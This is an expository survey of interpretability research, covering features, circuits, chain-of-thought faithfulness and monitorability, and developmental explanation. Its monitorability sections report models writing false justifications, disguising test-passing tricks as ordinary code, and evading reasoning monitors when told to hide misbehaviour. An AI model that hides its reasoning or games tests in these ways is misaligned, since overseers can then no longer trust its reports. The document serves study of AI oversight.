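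The missing boroughs are a fault of the autoencoder, so they don't show that larger models are harder to read. A larger dictionary might have included them, and a feature for Camden would be as easy to understand as one for Hackney. The number of features that someone has to read does grow with the model, however. An autoencoder can also do badly for reasons unrelated to the model. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) treats the number of different activations an autoencoder learns from as a separate variable from the total number it sees, including repeats. It also cites work showing that a badly chosen number of active features can cause an autoencoder to mix features together. A fair comparison between a small model and a large one would have to rule out such causes.

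Circuit tracing has similar limits. Anthropic's 2025 version builds a *replacement model*, in which sparse features stand in for some of the original components. For a single prompt, it then draws a graph of the active features and how they affected one another. Anthropic's researchers said this gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that understanding a graph took a few hours even for prompts of a few dozen words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that a circuit found this way may cover only part of the real mechanism, because the replacement features are approximations. The graphs can also be too large to follow until researchers prune them or group their parts.

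*ADAG* (2026) describes a method for automating this work. The method measures which parts of the input drive each feature and which outputs the feature affects, groups features with similar profiles, and has a language model describe each group and check the description. According to the paper, applying circuit tracing to larger models requires automation.

These difficulties show that a large model takes more work to explain, but not that any particular mechanism in it is more complicated. To find that out, researchers would have to trace the same behaviour in models of several sizes, using an equally faithful replacement model for each. Larger models may not have more complicated mechanisms, since the circuits in OpenAI's sparse networks shrank when the network grew and the number of working connections stayed the same.

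### More readable neurons, but a smaller share

The best independent evidence on how language models' internals change with size comes from neurons that different models share. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) ran the same 10 million tokens of text through pairs of separately trained models. They looked for *Rosetta neurons*, pairs of neurons, one from each model, that are each other's closest match as measured by the correlation between their activations. The language models had between about 100 million and 30 billion parameters, and a parallel study of vision models went up to 5 billion.

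The number of Rosetta neurons grew as the total number of neurons to the power of about 0.5 to 0.7. With a power of 0.6, ten times as many neurons means about four times as many Rosetta neurons, so their share falls to about 40% of what it was. Networks with random parameters produced hardly any matches and no such trend, which suggests the pattern comes from learning.

Rosetta neurons were also more selective in larger models. In larger language models, each one's effect on the output was more concentrated on a few words. In a family of vision models, Dravid and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that activated each neuron most and asked whether the images shared a single visual feature. The share of neurons that GPT-5.4 judged to pass this test rose with model size among Rosetta neurons and fell among the others.

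One of these neurons, from a model with 6.9 billion parameters, was active on JavaScript. When Dravid and colleagues used it to pick out JavaScript from code in several languages, its F1 score was 0.98. A second neuron was also active on JavaScript but had no counterpart in the other model, and its score was 0.09.

They explain the trend with a model of how a network might divide limited capacity among features. It ranks features by usefulness, and the feature ranked *r* is worth *r*^(−β), where β is greater than 1. Let *s* measure how cleanly a single neuron isolates a feature. The network tries to maximise the sum of usefulness × log(1 + *s*), but the total of all the *s* values can't exceed a budget proportional to the number of neurons, *N*. The best division is:

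- *s* = (*r*₀/*r*)^β − 1 for features ranked above a cutoff *r*₀
- *s* = 0 for all the others

Because of the logarithm, isolating a feature more cleanly brings diminishing gains, but the top features are useful enough that they still take up much of any extra capacity. As a result, the cutoff grows only in proportion to *N*^(1/β). If β is 5/3, the exponent is the 0.6 used above. The model also predicts that neurons already isolating a feature will become cleaner, which the measurements also suggest. However, it assumes that networks remain in superposition as they grow, and it doesn't derive this division of capacity from how networks learn.

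Whether larger models are harder to read therefore depends on what a researcher wants from them. Someone looking for a clean JavaScript neuron will probably do better with a large model, but someone trying to account for every neuron will find that a larger number and share of them have no counterpart elsewhere. Those neurons may still be readable, since a sparse autoencoder may be able to separate the features mixed together in them. The studyrelies on automatic measures of selectivity, so it doesn't show how well people would understand either group.

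### Guide Labs' scaling laws

*Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (Guide Labs, 2026) reports that models become easier to interpret as they grow, but the result applies only to models trained with the company's own recipe. Guide Labs develops interpretable language models, so it has a commercial interest in the answer.

For this recipe, Guide Labs labelled its training text with more than 33,000 concepts that people can understand. The network learns to recognise these concepts while learning to predict text. Near the end of the network, a *concept module* splits the activations into the labelled concepts, further concepts discovered during training, and a remainder. The last step is linear, so each word's score is exactly the sum of the contributions from these three parts.

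Guide Labs trained models of different sizes and measured four properties. These are how accurately the module detects labelled concepts, how separate it keeps them from the discovered ones, how much of each prediction passes through concepts, and how well a concept's effect on the output matches its label. All four improved with more training computation. To separate size from data, the company fitted each measure to a formula:

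- measure = *e* ± (*A*/*P*^α + *B*/*D*^β)

Here *P* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, *e* is the value the measure approaches as both grow, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The sign depends on whether a high or a low value is better. Detecting and separating concepts depended mostly on the number of parameters, while matching their labels depended mostly on the amount of data. For a model with 8 billion parameters, three of the four measures were close to predictions from much smaller models, and the fourth was better than predicted.

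The company's technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), describes the loss in capability as a small offset that stays fixed as models scale. The 8-billion-parameter model came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much training computation.

Recognising labelled concepts is part of this model's training, so it isn't surprising that larger networks do it better. None of the four measures tests whether people can predict the model's behaviour. The exact sum also covers only the last step. A reader can see that the concept "contract law" raised the score of a word, but a large, opaque network still computes how strongly that concept is active. Grote and Buchholz's objection to image classifiers that compare pictures with prototypes applies here too.

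The independent studies tested ordinary models, so they neither confirm nor refute Guide Labs' result. They do show that it doesn't extend to models in general. Dravid and colleagues found improvement in only a shrinking share of neurons, and Zimmermann and colleagues found no benefit from scale at all. Guide Labs accepts that ordinary training doesn't optimize for readable concepts and attributes the change to its own training method. If other researchers reproduce the result, it will be good evidence that the training objective can matter more than size.

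### The valley of confused abstractions

Interpretability might also rise and fall as models become more capable. Chris Olah, one of the founders of mechanistic interpretability, drew such a curve for a talk in about 2017, and the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger popularized it in a 2019 post. On the curve, very simple models are easy to understand. Somewhat stronger ones fall into a *valley of confused abstractions* because they can't represent the right concepts and rely on confused, rough substitutes. As models approach human ability, they learn crisp concepts that people share, and interpretability rises again. Beyond that point, their concepts become increasingly alien and interpretability falls.

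Olah gives some examples in a comment on *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?*, an online discussion of the idea. A network without a hidden layer that recognises handwritten digits is easy to understand, while one with a single hidden layer is very hard to understand. AlexNet, a much stronger image classifier from 2012, is noticeably easier, and InceptionV1 is easier still. He stresses that these are informal observations and that people shouldn't take the graph too seriously.

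InceptionV1 is another name for GoogLeNet, so the 2023 study begins roughly where Olah's examples end. Its results show no further rise in interpretability among more accurate models. This is consistent with a curve that has levelled off, but also with no relationship between capability and interpretability.

Language models seem to follow a different pattern. In the same discussion, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda objects that single-layer transformers are easier to interpret than large ones, whereas tiny image models are not easier to interpret than large image models. A defender can reply that today's large language models are still in the valley. But this reply could fit almost any result, because nobody has said in advance how capable a model has to be to leave the valley.

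In his comment, Olah also suggests other explanations for his examples. Small datasets may lead networks to memorise individual pictures, which could produce features that are hard to interpret. Some larger models may have less superposition, or the pattern may be specific to vision. Another commenter suggests that discrete symbols, such as words, are better suited to clean algorithms than continuous pixel values are. If any of these explanations is right, the apparent effect of capability comes from the data, the size of the network or the type of input.

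Another suggestion in the discussion is to plot the total amount of ability that people can explain, instead of the share. People may understand almost all of a tiny transformer that does very little, so the total could rise with capability even as the share falls. Dravid and colleagues later found something close to this for Rosetta neurons, although counting readable neurons isn't the same as counting explainable abilities.

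### Can people learn concepts from a superhuman system?

The far end of Olah's curve, where concepts become alien, is easiest to test in board games, because programs have played them better than any human for years. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for chess concepts in AlphaZero that people might not know and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

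AlphaZero explores many possible continuations before it moves. Schut and colleagues assumed that it prefers one continuation to another because of some concept, and that the concept corresponds to a direction in its activations. If *z*⁺ stands for the activations along the chosen line of play and *z*⁻ for those along a rejected one, they looked for a direction *v* such that:

- *v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ at every step, with the sum of the absolute values in *v* as small as possible

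The second condition favours directions that involve few neurons. For concepts where AlphaZero is avoiding something, the inequality is reversed.

Many of the directions found this way could be meaningless or apply to only one position, so the researchers filtered them. They took an earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves for a concept, trained it on example positions, and tested it on new ones. This test eliminated 97.6% of the directions. A second filter removed 27.1% of the rest because patterns from human games described them as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games did.

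Each grandmaster first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the remaining concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

The percentages make the gains look more precise than they are. With four puzzles per concept, three of the grandmasters attempted 12 puzzles in each test and the fourth attempted 16. Their gains were five, three, two and one more puzzles solved. Together, the four went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24.

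The grandmasters' comments suggest that they understood some of the plans. In one position, AlphaZero moved a bishop to provoke a pawn advance, then retreated the bishop to the square the grandmaster would have chosen straight away. After seeing the solution, the grandmaster called this clever because the advanced pawn became a weakness. That player solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before studying the solutions, and two of the four new ones afterwards. On another concept, giving up material to gain space, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before studying the solutions but missed its move in a new puzzle afterwards. Players also sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a more familiar one.

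The study had no control group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions, so some of the improvement may come from general practice or easier puzzles. Schut and colleagues did make this comparison with the student networks, which learned more from positions chosen for a concept than from random ones. The grandmasters learned from examples, as chess students usually do, without an account of how AlphaZero computes its moves. Their improvement is modest evidence that people can acquire some of a superhuman system's knowledge. Because the filters selected concepts that another network could learn, the experiment can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could acquire this way.

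## Does written reasoning stay informative as models improve?

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves had no account of how it chose them, but language models often write something that looks like one. A *chain of thought* is the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer, and developers train *reasoning models* to write it at length. People can read it without a sparse autoencoder or a circuit diagram. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) call this a unique opportunity for AI safety, because people can check the text for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but they warn that it may be fragile.

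There is good reason to expect a model's written reasoning to be informative. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out one after another before it produces the next word. For a longer calculation, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, as people do with long division, so the text is part of the computation. For a shorter one, the model may have computed its answer before it writes anything.

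A chain of thought can have three properties that are easy to confuse:

- It is *legible* if people can follow it.
- It is *faithful* if it reflects what produced the answer.
- It is *monitorable* if a reader can use it to predict some behaviour of interest, such as whether the model cheated on a test.

Suppose a model answers C to a chemistry question because the prompt mentioned that a professor prefers C, and then writes a clear chemical argument for C. The argument is legible but not faithful, because nobody could tell from it that the professor's opinion mattered. Suppose another model writes that a program's tests cover only two inputs, so it will write code that handles just those two. This leaves out nearly everything about how the model produced its code, but it is enough to show that the model cheated.

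In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) use a language model to rate written reasoning on its legibility and its *coverage*, meaning whether it contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. Several of the most capable models of 2025 scored highly on both when tested on difficult benchmarks. But a text with full coverage can still be unfaithful, since the model may have reached the answer in some other way.

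### Changing the text

One way to test faithfulness is to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes too. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this with a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes, reworded it or replaced it with dots. Dots did not improve accuracy and rewording hardly reduced it, so the benefit of reasoning seemed to come from its content rather than from extra computing time or information hidden in the phrasing.

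The model relied on its written reasoning much more for some tasks than for others. Reasoning changed its answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Lanham and colleagues then measured how often reasoning changed the answers of models of different sizes. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than one with 175 billion. In a separate test on sums, answers changed less often when the model was larger or the sum was easier. The researchers concluded that larger, more capable models produce less faithful reasoning on most of these tasks.

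This measures how much a model needs its reasoning, which is only indirect evidence of faithfulness. Someone who knows by heart that 7 × 8 is 56 can still explain it honestly. The comparison may also make very small models look less faithful than they are, since a model that nearly always picks option A will give the same answer with or without reasoning. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) corrected for this kind of bias in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) recounts that small models then looked much less unfaithful, and that the corrected score tracked accuracy so closely that it may not measure faithfulness at all.

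Xin's own experiment uses a task where every correct step is known. A model reads which letter is in each of four boxes, followed by a list of swaps, and writes down the new arrangement after each swap. Xin edited one of these arrangements and let the model continue. If the edit changed ABCD to BACD, a model that relies on the text should apply the remaining swaps to BACD. In the Qwen3 family, models with 0.6 billion parameters did this 16–18% of the time, and those with 14 billion did it 97–100% of the time.

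Small models often failed because they could not do the task at all. But among models that could do it reasonably well, larger ones relied more on the written reasoning, even counting only the problems that each model had solved correctly up to the edit.

The two studies are compatible. When a problem had four or more swaps, even Xin's largest models did no better than chance without writing out their reasoning, so they needed the text. With only two swaps, the success rate without writing rose from 9% to 58% between the smallest and largest Qwen3 models that had received further training after learning to predict text. Larger models therefore seem to need written reasoning for fewer tasks, but to rely on it more when they do need it. Xin tested one artificial task and no model above 14 billion parameters, and switched off Qwen3's long-reasoning mode, so the result may not apply to today's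 most capable reasoning models.

### Adding a hint

Researchers can also ask a model the same question twice, adding a hint the second time, such as a professor's opinion. If the model switches to the suggested answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Chua and Evans (2025) found in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 described the hint's influence in 59% of such cases, compared with 7% for a non-reasoning DeepSeek model.

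Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic got less encouraging results in April 2025. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian news article, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the hints it used 39% of the time on average, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25%. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that hints pointed to, and the models often wrote false justifications instead of mentioning the hints.

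Reasoning can be faithful even if it doesn't mention a hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a hint can affect the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness. The test probably underestimates faithfulness, but the omission still matters to a reader who wants to know whether a hint, such as a professor's opinion, changed the answer.

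*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 reasoning models and found almost no linear relationship between faithfulness and the number of parameters a model uses for each word (R² = 0.07). Two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3% and 81.0% for faithfulness. The models differ in training as well as size, so the study can't isolate the effect of size, but it shows that other differences can outweigh it.

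### Measuring monitorability

In December 2025, Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI published a set of tests that measure monitorability directly. A second model, the *monitor*, reads the first model's reasoning and answers a question about its behaviour. Depending on the test, the monitor has to detect whether a hint changed the answer, which steps the model took to solve a problem, or whether the output has some property, such as cheating on a coding task. The score, called g-mean², is:

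- g-mean² = share of positive cases the monitor detects × share of negative cases it correctly clears

A monitor that catches 80% of the cheating and clears 90% of the honest work scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags all work as cheating scores 0, and one that guesses with even odds scores about 0.25.

Guan and colleagues reported separate effects of three factors:

- **Reasoning length:** Longer chains of thought were generally more monitorable.
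- **Reinforcement learning:** This kind of training, which rewards a model for successful outputs, did not materially reduce monitorability at the scale they studied.
- **Model size:** A smaller model that reasoned at length could match the performance of a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was more monitorable. It also used more computation in total.

Xin's boxes illustrate why the smaller model would be easier to monitor. Suppose a problem has 12 swaps, and a small model can work out two swaps at a time without writing anything down, while a large one can work out four. The small model must write six arrangements and the large one only three. If both make a mistake, someone checking the text can narrow it down to two swaps for the small model and four for the large one. Both models may be equally accurate, but the large model does more of the work in its activations, where people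 can't easily read it.

### GPT-6 Astra and later models

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the details, applying the tests from 2025 with some additions and varying what the monitor can see.

| What the monitor saw | Astra's score compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's |
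|---|---|
| Reasoning only | Lower at most reasoning lengths, with a smaller gap for long reasoning |
| Actions and final outputs only | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most output lengths |

Most of the gap for reasoning came from Astra's shorter texts. It more often wrote little or nothing, and what it wrote often left out the evidence the monitor needed. When OpenAI compared long texts of equal length, the gap largely closed in several tests but not in all. In one test about health questions, a change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, yet its reasoning gave what looked like a justification independent of that change. In a coding test, Astra tended to describe a trick for passing impossible tests as ordinary code organisation, while GPT-5.6 Sol more openly described it as a way around the rules. OpenAI doesn't regard this as proof of deliberate concealment.

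Astra's higher scores for actions are partly good news, because in two tests its final answers more often mentioned what had influenced them. In other tests, the scores rose because the monitor made errors or because Astra was worse at hiding what it had done.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra before its release and could generally understand the model's reasoning, but found it more compressed than that of earlier models, with more phrases whose meaning was unclear. In tests where researchers told models to hide misbehaviour, Astra evaded monitors more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI as reporting that Astra's November successor evaded monitors even more often in some tests.

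Reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Exame describes a simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of GPT-6 Astra breaking rules. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI has not published the number of records or explained the difference, so this is weak evidence about monitors in general. But it suggests that a plausible explanation can lead a monitor to overlook an action it would otherwise have flagged. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening.

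### Capability, training or architecture?

Astra can do much more than earlier models without writing out its reasoning. AISI gave models mathematics competition problems and made them answer immediately. It estimated that Astra had a 50% chance of solving a problem that takes people 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI warns, however, that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data.

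Models are also getting better at controlling what they write. *Controllability* is how well a model follows instructions about its reasoning text, such as using only lowercase letters. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported low controllability in the most capable reasoning models. The system card published in September shows much higher controllability in Astra. In texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed such instructions only 1.7% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol managed 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. Text that a model can reshape on request is less reliable evidence of how it reached its answer.

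OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) uses these two abilities as imperfect proxies for monitorability. It finds that models that predict text better after their initial training can do more reasoning without writing it down, and that some changes to the architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase controllability. It concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

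This supports capability as a direct cause, since a model that needs to write less gives monitors less to read. But training also matters. Astra's controllability rose markedly during reinforcement learning, unlike that of earlier models, even though OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning text by grading it. This doesn't contradict the 2025 result, because controllability is a different measure and Astra is a later model.

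The details of reinforcement learning can also affect how informative written reasoning is. Chen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning at first made models mention hints more often, but the improvement levelled off. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics and found that allowing longer responses during training made it less monitorable in most subjects. So training models to write at length may not make them easier to monitor, despite the finding that longer texts are easier to monitor.

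The role of architecture is harder to judge. Fortune (2026) covered reports that Astra uses a *looped transformer*, which passes activations through the same layers several times and so can do more computation before writing a word. Several safety experts worried mainly that other companies would take the technique further, not that it had necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. OpenAI is quite confident that architecture doesn't explain the rise in controllability. But some architectural changes can improve a model's ability to work without writing out its reasoning, and architecture may have contributed to that ability in Astra.

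Astra probably writes shorter reasoning mainly because it is increasingly able to work without writing. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of that ability comes from better text prediction, reinforcement learning or architecture, because no published experiment varies these one at a time in a model like Astra.

Further training might reverse some of the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) proposes a method that aims to make even the least monitorable texts easier to monitor. The method withholds monitor feedback so that the model doesn't learn to evade a particular monitor, though the paper states that no training objective can guarantee this. Training a model to write more wouldn't make it depend on what it writes. If it can already solve a problem internally, the extra text may be as unnecessary as the reasoning that Lanham and colleagues removed from easy science questions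 in 2023.

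## What is a developmental explanation?

A developmental explanation describes how a model came to work the way it does, while features, circuits and written reasoning are evidence about how the finished model works. Biologists distinguished these two questions long before today's neural networks existed.

### How and why in biology

In 1961, the biologist Ernst Mayr observed that biologists were asking two kinds of question. As Nesse (2018) recounts in *Tinbergen's four questions*, some asked how an organism's structures work, and Mayr called the answers *proximate* causes. Others asked for what he called *ultimate* causes, which explain why organisms are the way they are. His example was a warbler that left New Hampshire on the night of 25 August. The proximate causes were the shortening days, which had prepared it to migrate, and a cold north wind, which set it off. The ultimate cause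 is that insect-eating birds starve in a northern winter, so the warblers that left in time were the ones that had descendants.

*Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians*, a paper on purpose in biology, stresses that Mayr's "why" is a question about further causes, not about a goal. Those causes lie in the bird's ancestry instead of its lifetime.

In 1963, Niko Tinbergen, a founder of the study of animal behaviour, expanded Mayr's two questions into four. Each question has an answer for the song of the white-crowned sparrow.

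| Question | What it asks | The sparrow's song |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | What in the animal produces the trait? | A chain of brain areas controls the muscles of the bird's voice organ |
| Development | How does the trait arise during one life? | A young male memorises the songs of nearby adults in his first two months or so, and later practises until he can copy them |
| Adaptive significance | How has the trait affected survival and reproduction? | Singing helps males to hold a territory and attract a mate |
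| Evolutionary history | How did the trait arise over generations? | Songbirds inherited the ability to learn songs from a common ancestor, while most of their closest relatives sing without learning |

Mechanism and development are proximate questions, while evolutionary history and adaptive significance are evolutionary ones. Nesse also groups the four by whether they describe a sequence, as development and evolutionary history do, or concern the trait in a single form, as mechanism and adaptive significance do.

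Laland and colleagues (2013) argue in *More on how and why* that biologists should drop the word "ultimate", because it lumps together a trait's function and its history, which can differ. Feathers, for example, probably kept dinosaurs warm before they helped any animal to fly. But they keep Mayr's warning that answers to different questions are not alternatives to each other. Tracing the sparrow's brain areas does not refute the claim that it learned its song from its neighbours.

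Philosophers make a similar distinction about explanation in general. In 1984, Wesley Salmon called an account of how something came about *etiological* and an account of what it consists in *constitutive*. An etiological explanation of why a pond has ice on it is that the temperature fell below zero last night, and a constitutive explanation of why the ice is hard is that its molecules are locked in a lattice. Mechanistic explanations of neural networks are constitutive, and developmental ones are etiological.

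Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues (2019) applied Tinbergen's questions to machines in *Machine behaviour*. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) rewords them for AI. In its wording, development covers the engineering methods that give a machine its behaviour, such as its data and architecture. Evolution covers the incentives that shaped the dominant kinds of model, and function covers the purpose a machine serves. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Concept 1*, a summary of the same framework, is closer to Tinbergen on function, since it covers how a machine's effects make machines of its kind more or less common.

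On this scheme, training is development. Other writers compare it to evolution, and both comparisons are partly right. Training changes one network over time, as growing up changes one animal, and there is usually no population of competing networks. But its objective favours some changes over others, much as reproductive success does in evolution.

### Four accounts of a trained network

At least four kinds of account are called developmental explanations of a trained network. A network that McClelland and colleagues trained on facts about living things shows how they differ. Partway through training, its output for a goat was "dog".

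| Account | Question it answers | Answer for the goat |
|---|---|---|
| Training recipe | What procedure produces a network like this one? | Start a layered network with random parameters and adjust them to reduce its errors on facts about living things |
| Objective | What did training favour? | Low average error, and "dog" is the best guess for an animal that the network can't yet identify |
| Stages | In what order did its abilities appear? | It had separated animals from plants, but not yet goats from dogs |
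| Influential examples | Which training examples led to this behaviour? | The many facts about dogs |

A training recipe explains what a whole class of networks has in common. To find out what would happen if one ingredient were different, a researcher can change it and train a new network.

An explanation by objective uses a single ingredient of the recipe to account for a particular trait. Neuroscientists explain brains this way, although nobody wrote down the objective. *Inferring the function performed by a recurrent neural network* describes the usual method. Researchers suppose that a brain circuit performs some function, such as passing on what the senses detect with little loss of information. They work out how the best possible circuit would behave, given limits such as noise and energy, and compare that with recordings. Researchers have found it difficult to test rigorously which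 function, if any, a real circuit performs.

Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016) hypothesise in *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* that the brain optimises many objectives, which differ between brain areas and change as the brain develops.

Engineers know an artificial network's objective because they chose it. But the objective explains only the traits that help the network meet it, and a network can usually meet it in more than one way. The 30 parity networks all performed the same task perfectly, yet they needed different numbers of units.

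An account of stages gives the order in which they occur. It doesn't by itself explain why one stage leads to the next, and it may describe only changes in the network's behaviour, not changes inside it.

The influence of a training example is the difference that it made:

- influence of an example = output after training with it − output after training without it

Søgaard warns that estimates of influence are generally unreliable and hard to evaluate. How much an example changes a network depends on the errors the network is making at that point. So if two networks start from different random parameters, different examples will influence them, even if both see the same data in the same order.

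The smallest possible case is a network with one weight, *w*. Given an input *x*, it answers "yes" if *w* × *x* is above zero, and when it wrongly answers "no", the learning rule adds *x* to *w*. Network A starts with *w* = −1 and network B with *w* = 1. Both then see *x* = 2, for which the right answer is "yes". Network A computes −2, answers "no" and changes its weight to −1 + 2 = 1. Network B computes 2, answers "yes" and keeps its weight. The example reversed A's answer but had no effect on B. So a claim that an example caused some behaviour applies to one training run and may be false for another run of the same recipe.

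### What makes an explanation mechanistic?

None of these four accounts is a mechanistic explanation as Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi define it in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their definition has four conditions:

- *Model-level*: the explanation is about the neural network itself. It leaves out the surrounding software, such as tools the model can use or the method for choosing a word from its predictions.
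- *Ontic*: it refers to things that are really in the network, and not to convenient fictions that help people predict it.
- *Causal-mechanistic*: it follows the process from cause to effect, step by step, with no unexplained gaps.
- *Falsifiable*: some possible observation would show it to be wrong.

Reading a model's chain of thought fails the first condition, because the text is a product of the whole system. Explaining a model by its objective fails the third. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would call such an explanation *telic*, meaning that it explains something by its purpose, as when someone says the heart is for pumping blood. Influential training examples are real causes, but they explain how the parameters got their values, whereas a mechanistic explanation starts from those values and follows an input through to the output.

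Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want explanations to be right about the intermediate steps. In ARC's small network, for example, the neuron said to hold the largest number before the latest one must hold 3 after the inputs 3 and 5. An explanation that only predicted the network's final answers would not have to pass this check.

Another reason to look inside a model is to find out what it relied on for a particular answer. Someone who treats the model as an oracle can still have grounds for believing it, such as its track record or some knowledge of how it was trained. But these grounds are the same for every answer, so they don't reveal what any particular answer was based on.

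### Lillicrap and Kording's proposal

Lillicrap and Kording doubt that anyone can compress a broadly capable system, so they propose dividing it into compact principles and incompressible data. For an image classifier, the principles are the architecture, objective and learning rule, and the data are the labelled pictures. For a brain, the principles are its anatomy and the rules by which its connections change, and the data are everything the animal experiences. People may then be able to understand how the principles turn the data into a working system, even if they can't understand the result.

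For brains, the size of the genome gives some support to this division. Lillicrap and Kording put the information in human DNA at no more than 6 billion bits, much of it redundant. An adult brain has very roughly 100 trillion connections between neurons, or about 17,000 for every bit. Genes can't specify the connections one by one, so they must mostly set up general rules for growth and learning. Lillicrap and Kording caution that nobody knows how much information the non-coding parts of DNA convey.

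Lillicrap and Kording say neuroscientists should ask how the brain "learns to work" before they ask how it works. Those who map the brain's wiring would concentrate on its large-scale layout and on small, recurring patterns of connection, because genes probably determine these. They would spend less time on which individual neuron connects to which, since that is probably learned. Those who record brain activity would ask which objective, architecture and course of learning would have produced that activity.

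They also argue that knowing the recipe is useful in practice, because someone who knows it can change it and train a different network. Without the recipe, a trained network is of little use beyond the task it already performs.

The principles are the same whatever the data, which limits what they can explain. An engineer could run the same training code on photographs of cats or on x-rays, so the code can't explain why a network recognises one and not the other. The explanation also needs the data, which Lillicrap and Kording say nobody can take in. This is less of a problem when a short summary of the data is enough. For example, if a network mistakes a goat for a dog because dogs were the most frequent animal in its training set, nobody has to read the whole set to understand the mistake.

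Søgaard considers a similar shortcut. He estimates that the full training history of a network with *n* parameters, trained on *m* batches of data, involves at least *m* × *n*² interactions. A researcher could instead try to predict the final parameters from *d* general characteristics of the data, which involves only *d* × *n* interactions. With a million parameters, a million batches and 50 characteristics, this reduces the number of interactions from at least 10^18 to 50 million. But the shortcut skips everything that happened during training, and Søgaard accepts that what remains may still be too large to understand.

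Ierusalem and Senin object to the proposal itself. They say that understanding a network's code doesn't amount to understanding the network, just as describing the brain in the language of physics doesn't amount to understanding the brain. An engineer often can't trace the effects of a mistake in a network's architecture the way a programmer could in ordinary code, and has to look for rules of thumb that work. Ierusalem and Senin would accept that someone understood networks if that person could hear that the best network for a task has 100 layers and reply that 101 would be better.

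Rahwan and colleagues agree that simple training code can produce complex results, and that even people who have the source code may not be able to predict what a system will do. Lillicrap and Kording don't really deny this. They say people understand trained networks far less deeply than they understand the code, and they present their advice to neuroscientists as provisional. Ierusalem and Senin are right about how much the recipe leaves unexplained, but they don't show that studying the finished brain would help neuroscientists explain more.

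### Is growing a system enough to explain it?

Social scientists have debated a similar standard. Joshua Epstein (1999) proposed that they explain large-scale patterns, such as an unequal distribution of wealth, by growing them in a computer model. The researcher places a varied population of simulated people, or agents, in an environment, lets them follow simple local rules and sees whether the pattern appears. In *Remarks on the Foundations of Agent-Based Generative Social Science*, Epstein (2005) gives this standard as a motto, "If you didn’t grow it, you didn’t explain it", and in logical notation:

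- for every pattern *x*: not grown(*x*) → not explained(*x*)

He criticises the habit of explaining a pattern by showing that it is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody would gain by changing only their own behaviour. That doesn't show how people would reach the equilibrium in a reasonable time, or whether they would reach it at all. The same objection applies to explaining a network by its objective. Training may never reach the best possible parameters, since in deep networks it usually ends at a solution that is only better than its close neighbours.

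Epstein rejects the converse of his motto, that growing a pattern is always enough to explain it. His example is a model of where the Anasazi, a people of the American Southwest, built their settlements. If the simulated Anasazi had reached the right places by stumbling around backward and blindfolded, the model would have produced the pattern without explaining it.

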